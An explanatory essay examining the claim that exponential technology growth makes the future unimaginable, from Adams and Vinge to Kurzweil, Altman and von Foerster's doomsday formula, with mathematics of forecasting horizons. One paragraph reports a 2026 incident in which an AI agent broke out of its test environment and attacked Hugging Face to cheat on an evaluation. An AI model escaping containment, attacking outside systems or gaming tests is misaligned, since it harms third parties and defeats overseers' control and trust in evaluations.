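# Exponential technology trends and the claim that the future is unimaginable

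## The argument and the meanings of "unimaginable"

Trend extrapolation means predicting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of growth will continue. It is probably the simplest kind of forecasting, and people use it for populations, prices and machines. Since the early 1980s, a number of writers on technology have used it to argue that growth will soon carry the world past a point beyond which nobody can foresee or understand what happens. This point is usually called the technological singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who gave it this name, meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he held the future to be unknowable. Others use the term for very fast change in general, which causes a good deal of confusion.

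The growth in question is mostly exponential, which means that a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who noted in the mid-1970s, when he was chairman of the chip-maker Intel, that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months.

Suppose that a dollar buys one unit of computing today and that the amount doubles every two years. A dollar will buy 32 units in ten years, 1,024 in twenty, and a little over a million in forty. Someone who sees only the first two years, when the amount grows by one unit, might expect it to grow by one unit every two years. That person would expect 3 units after four years and get 4, a small error, but after twenty years would expect 11 and get 1,024. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Kurzweil (2001)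 blames most bad long-range forecasts on this mistake, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. People make it because an exponential curve looks much like a straight line over a short period, and short periods are mostly what they remember.

### The argument in five steps

Different authors leave out different pieces, but the full argument goes like this:

1. Measures of technology, above all of computing, have grown exponentially.
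2. They will go on doing so.
3. Change will therefore soon exceed anything in the past, or machines will exceed human minds.
4. People cannot imagine such a world, or foresee what such minds will do.
5. So the future beyond that point is unimaginable.

Anyone can check step 1 against records. Step 2 is an extrapolation and has the weaknesses of any extrapolation. Step 3 contains an "or" that joins two different arguments. The first, the argument from pace, is that the future is unimaginable because change will become too fast or too large. The second, the argument from superior minds, is that the future is unimaginable because beings smarter than us will shape it. This second argument also assumes that more computing power sooner or later yields more intelligence, which the curves do not show.

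The argument also changes subject between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is about people, presumably people alive now with their current brains, but step 5 sounds like a fact about the future itself. Whether this change is harmless depends on what "unimaginable" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "unimaginable"

Sometimes the future is merely unpredictable, meaning we can describe the possible outcomes but cannot say which will happen. Before a football match, for example, spectators know that either side could win or the match could be a draw, but not which result to expect.

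An outcome is unconceived when nobody has yet thought of it, though someone could. For example, a parent childproofing a kitchen might list the knives, the stove and the bleach but not think of the child putting the car keys in the bin, even though that would be easy to imagine.

Other things are unpicturable, meaning that we can describe them but cannot picture them or know what experiencing them would be like. People expecting their first baby can know that it will wake them at night and still say, a few months later, that they had no idea what that would be like.

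In its strongest sense, "unimaginable" means incomprehensible, so humans could not understand the outcome even if somebody explained it to them. An everyday example has to come from another species, because anything a reader could follow would not be incomprehensible to humans. A dog can watch its owner fill in a tax return and see the form clearly, but no explanation would make the dog understand it.

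Something can be impossible to picture, predict or understand without being all three. Kurzweil retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The total is about 18 million trillion grains, and growing them at ten grains to the square inch would take fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Nobody can picture that much rice, but the number of grains is easy to calculate exactly. A football match is easy to picture, but its result can't be calculated in advance. A dog will never understand employment, yet it may know to the minute when its owner comes home from work, so even something incomprehensible can be partly predictable.

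*Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 post in a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's ideas, distinguishes the two mildest senses of "unimaginable". The first is ordinary ignorance of how things will turn out: people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. The second, which the post takes to be Vinge's worry, is "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". If that reading is right, a long list of failed forecasts doesn't establish Vinge's claim, because a failed forecast is still a possibility that somebody imagined.

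Evidence for one sense is therefore not automatically evidence for another. The most common mistake is probably to infer that something is incomprehensible because it is unpicturable. A writer cannot picture something because the numbers or speeds involved are enormous, and concludes that people cannot understand it.

### The argument from pace: Adams and von Neumann

The American historian Henry Adams made a version of the argument before electronic computers existed. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* dated 1904, he used the world's coal output as a rough measure of the power available to people. It had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Extrapolating from such progress, he supposed that an American living in 2000 would think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind".

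Five years later, in an essay titled *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams used his law to calculate a date. He divided history into phases and assumed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase would follow for about four years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams allowed that if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come around 2025.

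The dates depend on measuring time in years. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same rule applied to the same history gives an electric phase of 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen. A law's predictions should not change with the unit of time. Still, Adams had the main pieces of the argument from pace: a measured trend, a rule for continuing it, and minds that an earlier age could not imagine. His version required only that people handle more and more power, not that superhuman beings appear.

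The word "singularity" enters the argument with the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least with his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial tribute, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

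This is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, though later writers often present it as von Neumann's own words. A draft of the tribute survives with the letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged about it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute where von Neumann had worked, replied that he would not change a word. In the draft, the sentence before the summary does quote von Neumann directly, but it concerns his fear that humanity's interests may change and its curiosity about science may cease.

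Ulam wrote that human affairs could not *continue*, not that nobody could foresee what would replace them. People can know that an arrangement is about to end and still have a good idea of what comes next. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity. Both men knew this, and the term works well as an image of unpredictability, but it is unclear whether either of them meant it technically.

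Von Neumann's published view was that accelerating technology was dangerous but could still be reasoned about. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that technology was heading into a crisis because the world had become too small and too badly organised for it. For two centuries the industrial revolution had been able to spread into new territory, but now it was running out of room. He then speculated about the technologies of the next 25 years.

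### The argument from superior minds: Good and Vinge

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument a different basis. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

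Good's argument requires only one machine of the right kind, not an exponential trend. The intelligence explosion would follow even if people reached that machine slowly and by an irregular path. His argument, as stated, concludes that human intelligence would be left behind, but not that the future would be unimaginable. Vinge added that the people left behind would be unable to see where the intelligence that had surpassed them had gone.

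The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives as its earliest citation a short piece that Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own. History will then reach a turning point as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole, and the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". This is a claim that the future will be incomprehensible, but the symptom he described was a problem for science-fiction writers. They could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. If an author can't think of a convincing plot, that future is unconceived, but it takes a further argument to show that no human could conceive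 of it.

Ten years later, Vinge set out the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used the hardware trend only to date the event. Largely because computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

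Vinge also acknowledged that the trend might not continue. At a 1992 workshop, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's raw power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain the trend. He thought there would still be some very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, but progress would end.

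Vinge thought nobody could see past the event because something other than humans would then start to drive what happens. He described science-fiction writers meeting "an opaque wall across the future" at that point. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought machines that ran such experiments even faster would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

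Although that analogy involves a lot of speed, Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are human-equivalent but run faster, say a million times faster, from strongly superhuman ones, which are better in some way that speed can't supply. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, so the wall, if there is one, cannot be due to speed alone.

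In a January 2001 interview with *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge contrasted his view with von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as saying that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, which goes further than Ulam's sentence. Vinge said his own view was much like this but not quite the same, because for him the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Once the creative impetus no longer comes from us, he said, the outcome becomes in some sense unknowable.

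The two arguments call for different evidence. If the obstacle is the pace of change, the relevant evidence includes growth curves, the record of past forecasts, and how well people cope with rapid change. The answer also depends heavily on the forecaster's tools, since someone with faster tools can keep up with faster events. If the obstacle is superior minds, the question is whether a lesser mind can predict or understand a greater one, and even a perfect record of predicting the price of computing would not answer it. Either argument could hold without the other. Superhuman machines might arrive slowly in a sluggish economy, and ordinary engineers might produce a flood of new inventions without such machines.

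### Later versions: Broderick, Kurzweil and Altman

The writers who popularized the idea mostly mixed the two arguments. The Australian writer Damien Broderick named his 1997 book *The Spike* after the shape of the curve and subtitled it *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. He expected the upheaval around 2050, or maybe even 2030. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) reported a 1995 lecture by Vinge and gave the argument from pace, explaining that "imagination simply fails" when change runs at a thousand times the customary rate. A little further on, he gave the argument from superior minds, in which the future starts to go "completely opaque" when a human-level machine takes charge of its own development.

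Broderick separately warned that trends become less reliable the farther one projects them. Nobody can guess what a physicist will come up with ten years from now, let alone forty, he argued, and extending a curve is in the end "nothing but guesswork and faith". This warning is sensible, but it creates two problems for the argument. If it is true, the future was already opaque in 1950, even without a spike. It also undermines step 2, the assumption that the curves will continue, and any date for the Spike depends on that assumption.

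Kurzweil had no such doubts about the curves. His law of accelerating returns holds that evolution, in which he includes technology, speeds up exponentially because the products of each stage are used to build the next. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When he plotted computing speed per dollar for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he found that the doubling time was falling. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

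He then turned to progress as a whole, whose rate he took to be doubling every decade. At that pace, 25 years would bring a century's worth of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. These figures come out if one applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade: ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. Smooth compounding gives about 15,000 years for the century, a difference that hardly matters. The unit matters much more, because a "year of progress", unlike a number of transistors, depends on somebody's judgement about which changes are important.

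Kurzweil accepted steps 1 to 3 in about as strong a form as anyone has, calling the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he rejected the conclusion. When he finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past the arrival of superior machines. After twenty years of thinking about it, he believed that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. He also expected humans to merge with their technology and become much smarter, so the "we" in the claim that we cannot understand the future would itself change. He considered the apparent break a matter of perspective, because growth rates remain finite throughout and the curve has no mathematical rupture.

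Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took this further in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay of 10 June 2025. He wrote that we are "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started, then added that things were so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The same day, he said he was proud of the essay's line that the singularity "happens bit by bit" when seen from a relativistic perspective, which Windows Central quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful*.

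The image comes from black holes. An essay from the Long Now Foundation describes the event horizon as the region where light and everything else disappears from our universe, and the singularity as the anomaly at the centre, where the laws of science break down. Someone watching from outside can see nothing past the horizon, but a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing it. Altman described roughly the traveller's experience, so although he used the vocabulary of an unknowable future, he dropped most of the claim that the future is unknowable.

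By July 2026 Altman was saying in a podcast interview that we are now in the singularity, and Elon Musk posted much the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses these remarks alongside an incident from the previous week, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task humans had set and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. He thought a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

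The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terminology. If Altman is right that the singularity has begun and that daily life goes on much as before, then either the singularity does not prevent people from foreseeing the future or he is using the term for something other than what Vinge meant. Vinge's side can be partly defended with the idea of a prediction horizon, the time beyond which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guesses. This horizon moves forward as the observer moves through time. Perhaps 2026 did lie beyond the horizon of a writer in 1983, while people living in 2026 can still foresee some of what comes next. But a limit that moves forward in this way is much less alarming than a fixed one.

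### Three claims in one word

In 1998, in a published exchange over Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished at least three meanings of "the singularity". Verticality is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Unpredictability is a point beyond which we can know nothing, except perhaps that we can know nothing. Under this division, Good argued for Superintelligence, Kurzweil for Verticality and Superintelligence without Unpredictability, and Vinge for all three.

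Bostrom then asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that the singularity had failed to happen or that it had happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He granted that this is a purely verbal question, but thought it unfortunate that people had built Unpredictability into the definition, because it tends to stop them thinking. Unpredictability is also a very strong claim. It holds that nobody can know about the world after superintelligence, not just that we know little about it. Someone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could anticipate how any present action would affect the world afterward.

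Vinge's reply shows how he ranked the three. As *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) quotes him, he pointed out that people are building devices that run simulations faster than biological brains can, and he thought it plausible that the speed-up would have "the appearance of 'Verticality'". He thus treated pace as a by-product of the new minds. The same month, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points and left out verticality. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". "Less understandable" is much weaker than "far beyond our understanding", and is an early sign of the softening in his later views. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still used the comparative, describing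 what lies past the singularity as intrinsically less knowable than what came before, and added that nothing need become infinite there.

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher who sorted singularity thinking into three schools much like Bostrom's three claims, observed that the schools' core ideas support each other but their strong versions tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the computers of 2099. This assumes that the new minds will not change the curve, which contradicts Good, and that some things about their world can be known decades ahead, which contradicts Vinge's 1983 view. Someone who uses the curve to date the wall has to stop trusting the curve at that date, and needs a reason for doing so that does not come from the curve.

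## What growth curves imply about how far ahead one can see

The shape of a growth curve could itself be a reason to think the future is unimaginable if it contained a point past which nobody can see. Whether any growth curve has such a point is a mathematical question, and it is fairly easy to answer once we define "seeing ahead".

Suppose that an observer can foresee the world until some quantity, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, has grown K-fold. If K is 1,000, the observer can foresee a world with up to a thousand times today's computing per dollar, and can only guess about anything later. K is an illustrative assumption. Nobody has measured it, and it may not exist, because people foresee some things about a changed world much better than others. But assuming it exists favors the argument from pace, because growth then eventually makes the future unforeseeable, and the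 only open question is when.

### The horizon on different curves

In H years, exponential growth at rate r multiplies a quantity by e^(rH). The observer's horizon is the H at which this factor reaches K, so:

H = ln K / r

With a doubling time of two years, r is about 0.35 per year. If K is 1,000, the horizon H is about 20 years, since ten doublings make 1,024. The formula does not depend on today's date, so the horizon stays 20 years ahead. An observer in 1983 could see to 2003, and an observer in 2003 could see to 2023. At that pace, computing per dollar would have grown about three-million-fold between 1983 and 2026, so 2026 would indeed have been beyond the horizon of a writer in 1983. Better foresight extends the horizon slowly, since raising K from a thousand to a million only moves it from 20 years to 40.

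Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a definite date. The simplest example comes from a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years, and machines as able as human engineers then take over the engineering, their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers this reasoning the most compelling argument for a singularity, although he expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity.

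Suppose a quantity is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is the date of the infinity. For the quantity to grow K-fold, the time remaining has to shrink K-fold. After H years the time remaining is T − t − H, so T − t − H = (T − t)/K, and therefore:

H = (1 − 1/K)(T − t)

If K is 1,000, the observer can always see 99.9 percent of the way to T. Fifty years beforehand, the observer can see to within 18 days of T, and one year beforehand, to within about nine hours. The distance the observer can see ahead shrinks to zero as T approaches. Even an observer with a K of a trillion can't see past T, so T is an opaque wall at the same date for everybody.

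Between the two lies double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's figures for computing, with their falling doubling time, roughly follow this pattern. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives it from the assumption that an AI's growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of its ability. If the growth rate is now g and is itself growing at rate a, the horizon is:

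H = (1/a) ln(1 + a ln K / g)

The number of years an observer can see ahead keeps shrinking as the growth rate g rises, but it never reaches zero, so every future date eventually comes into view.

The table gives the horizon in years for each curve when K is 1,000. The first two curves start with a growth rate that would double the quantity in two years. On the double-exponential curve, the growth rate then doubles every 20 years. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity 50 years from now.

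| Years from now | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 15.2 | 49.95 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 29.97 |
| 40 | 19.9 | 4.6 | 9.99 |
| 49 | 19.9 | 3.4 | 0.999 |
| 60 | 19.9 | 2.4 | no meaningful value |

On a logistic curve, the horizon eventually disappears, because once the remaining growth to the ceiling is less than K-fold, the observer can see the rest of the curve.

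How far ahead one can see depends a lot on which growth curve applies, and past growth may not settle that. In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them, and AI then takes over the work. From then on, AI's ability grows at a rate proportional to its own nth power. Growth stays exponential if n is 1, but the formula reaches infinity at a finite date if n is anything above 1. If n is 2, processor performance doubles every 18 months, and human brains start 100 times ahead, this takes about 12 years, with ten years of catching up and a little over two of hyperbolic growth.

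Kendiukhov offers these numbers as an illustration and points out that any of the versions can fit the present trend with a suitable constant, so we can't tell from the trend which is right. Someone with a perfect record of computing prices over a century could still not know whether there was a wall ahead. That depends on what happens when machines improve themselves, which was Good's subject.

### Kelly's mirage and Kurzweil's reply

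In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a well-known objection based on the constant horizon of exponential growth, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book The Technium. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up near the right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. With a two-year doubling time, the last ten years of any long chart contain about 97 percent of the growth on it, whatever year the chart ends.

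Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". He supposed that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then, and that someone in 3006 would conclude the same about their own time.

Kelly's case rested partly on a mistake about charts. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, and a forecaster can reasonably extend that line. But Kelly's example was a chart with two logarithmic axes, on which Kurzweil had plotted the pace of major events in biological and technological history against the number of years before the present. A logarithmic axis that counts back from the present never reaches it, so a line that climbs steadily toward that end appears to reach infinity "now", regardless of when the chart is drawn. Kurzweil (2006),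 in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called extending this chart "utterly invalid" and explained that he had meant it to show only that the pace had quickened. The mirage on ordinary charts remains, because H = ln K / r does not depend on the date.

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere on the curve, but he argued that its consequences vary. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed the world far more.

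This seems right, and Kelly's argument about shapes doesn't account for it. A steadily growing quantity passes a fixed landmark only once, whether that is the number of people who could ever go online or the computing power of a human brain. But these landmarks come from the world rather than the curve. Kurzweil put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, and we can use a trend to predict roughly when computers will pass that figure. The date isn't very sensitive to his estimate. If computing power doubles every two years, a brain ten times as powerful as he thought would delay the date by less than seven years. The trend doesn't explain why nobody should be able to see past that date, so any explanation has to come from the argument from superior minds.

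Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity, and said that seeing past it was "difficult rather than impossible". He pointed out that people can infer what conditions are like inside a black hole without looking in. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. Their exchange leaves little support for the claim that exponential growth creates a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future.

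### The choice of scale and of observer

Even the claim that growth is explosive depends on how one measures it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the power of a sound doubles every second, it grows about a thousandfold in ten seconds, but its level on the logarithmic decibel scale rises steadily by about 3 decibels per second.

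The horizon for the same noise also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a listener can foresee the noise until its power has grown a thousandfold, the horizon is always ten seconds. If the listener can instead foresee it until the number of decibels has doubled, the horizon is ten seconds at 30 decibels and 20 seconds at 60, and it keeps receding as the noise gets louder.

A change of scale can also make steady progress look explosive. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, its skill goes to infinity at the moment the program becomes perfect, even though the program has only learned to play chess perfectly. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

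This kind of objection has limits. A hyperbolic curve still reaches infinity on the same date when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Some quantities also have natural units. Population is a number of people, so the count is a more natural measure than its logarithm. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so "exponential growth in intelligence" doesn't mean much until somebody specifies a scale and justifies it.

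How far ahead one can see depends as much on the observer as on the scale. In the 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay, Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does. He thought it had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of where civilization was heading and would keep finding the future about equally confusing.

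Hutter considers an extreme case of this dependence, in which a society of software minds runs on faster and faster computers while ordinary humans watch. At first the humans can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their recorders can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistics, much as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. In the end the society may look like noise, because its members have good reason to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

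If minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the minds can't detect the change, except that the outside world seems to slow down and finally stop. This happens because they experience an endless future within a finite stretch of human time.

If computing speed doubles every two years of the inhabitants' own time, growth is exponential by their clocks. The horizon formulas then imply that an inhabitant with a K of 1,000 always sees about 20 years ahead. By human clocks the same growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date, so the horizon of a human with the same K shrinks to zero as that date approaches. Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures, and physical limits would stop the speed-up long before infinity, but the scenarios show that whether growth has such a date can depend on whose clock measures it.

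### The population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Hyperbolic growth has a real and very famous example. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula to them, where t is the year:

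N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food and space. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supposed that people, who can communicate, would cooperate more effectively against nature as their numbers rose, so a larger population would grow faster. Growth is hyperbolic if the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so the paper used a hyperbolic formula. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent. The paper predicted that on doomsday people would not starve but would "be squeezed to death", and calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

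The exact date was a joke. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, but the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with him. As Rocha understood it, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless a fixed model is, and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

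As a forecast, the formula did well for decades and then failed completely:

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | a little over 8 |

For a long time the real population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-ups that include "Is Doomsday on Target?", published in *Science* in 1975, and a 1987 piece whose title includes "Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1987 there were about 5 billion people, while the formula gave 4.7 billion. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also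 says it worked until the 1990s.

Yet Kendiukhov dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 1970. Both dates are defensible, because one is based on the size of the population and the other on its growth rate. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but the real rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell. By 1994 it was about half the 3 percent the formula required. The total still matched the formula only because the population had earlier risen above it, and that lead was shrinking. The formula therefore gave an excellent forecast of the total in 1994, a generation after the growth pattern it assumed had ended.

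The main change was that people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. The formula assumed that the gains from living in a larger and more capable society would go into faster population growth. Instead, as people became richer and better educated and got access to contraception, they used much of what they gained to have smaller families.

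Cohen's criticism applies to the formula, but not quite to the article, which ended by recommending a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children. The formula had no meaningful value after November 2026, but people could still imagine and understand the world that arrived instead. The article had described one of its main features, smaller families, 66 years earlier.

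Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeats the exercise with modern data. He plots 1 divided by the population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line falling toward zero. Between 1700 and 2000 the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, not far from the original date, but after 2000 they bend away from zero. Before 1700 growth was slower and followed a different curve, so the pattern lasted about three centuries rather than the two thousand years von Foerster's group supposed.

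Yakovenko therefore adds a term that keeps the line from reaching zero, and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. In 2024 the United Nations, which projects births and deaths country by country, put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The extra term removes the infinity but doesn't explain why people have fewer children, so the new date is probably about as trustworthy as the old one.

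### What an infinity in a formula means

The population formula gives biologically impossible growth long before doomsday. One day before the date, it gives 62 trillion people and a doubling time of about 12 hours, though pregnancy takes nine months. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months in the spring of 2025, so by then at the latest, some factor it left out had to limit growth.

Infinities in physics and engineering usually have the same explanation. The Prandtl–Glauert formula, which engineers use to estimate the pressure on a thin wing, is a good example. It starts with the pressure that the wing would experience if air were incompressible and multiplies it by:

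1 / √(1 − M²)

Here M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The factor is 1.15 at half the speed of sound, 1.67 at 80 percent, and about 7 at 99 percent. At the speed of sound it is infinite, but the pressure on a real wing stays finite. The formula assumes that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, which lets engineers ignore certain terms in the full equations of airflow. Near the speed of sound the disturbances become large, shock waves form, and the ignored terms matter more than the ones the formula keeps.

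Aircraft did run into serious trouble near the speed of sound, so the infinity was a useful warning. But although the theory for slower flight failed at that speed, engineers could still work out how wings would behave beyond it. In 1925 the Swiss engineer Jakob Ackeret published a formula for wings moving faster than sound, in which √(M² − 1) replaces √(1 − M²). Chuck Yeager became the first pilot to exceed the speed of sound in level flight 22 years later, in 1947.

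*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows that some infinities can come from treating growth in separate steps as if it were continuous. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows each year by a quarter of its square. If the growth is treated as continuous, the quantity reaches infinity after exactly four years. Calculated in yearly steps, it is only 3.7 after four years, then 7.0, 19 and 111 in the next three. This growth is still explosive, but the quantity is finite in every year, so the calculation never has to stop.

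Bellina and colleagues apply this to population and to lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, whose pace fits hyperbolic curves that reach infinity in 2027 or 2029. They advise against using such fits for long-range prediction because the continuous and stepwise versions diverge increasingly as the date approaches. Another problem is that somebody has to choose the milestones, and Hutter warns about data selection in singularity charts generally.

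The infinities still have some value. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard them as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That fairly describes the population formula, since growth could not continue on that curve and did not. But the formula gave no information about whether the change would come through famine, war or small families, and the change began more than fifty years before the date when the formula's population becomes infinite.

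A 2023 paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* argues that the word "singularity", taken literally, refers to an infinity, a mathematical artefact that probably never occurs in nature. If people mean it metaphorically, as a vast upheaval that exponential growth will bring, the data don't support the prediction because they fit a logistic curve equally well. If neither meaning works, the word is nonsense, and the paper recommends giving it up.

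The objection to the literal meaning is correct, but it doesn't rule out drastic change, just as an aircraft can break up without infinite pressure. Hutter accepts that physics forbids a true singularity, but notes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a world approaching those limits would be vastly different from ours. The objection to the metaphorical meaning concerns whether growth will continue, a question that only the records of actual technologies can help answer. This objection also doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't rely on an exponential trend.

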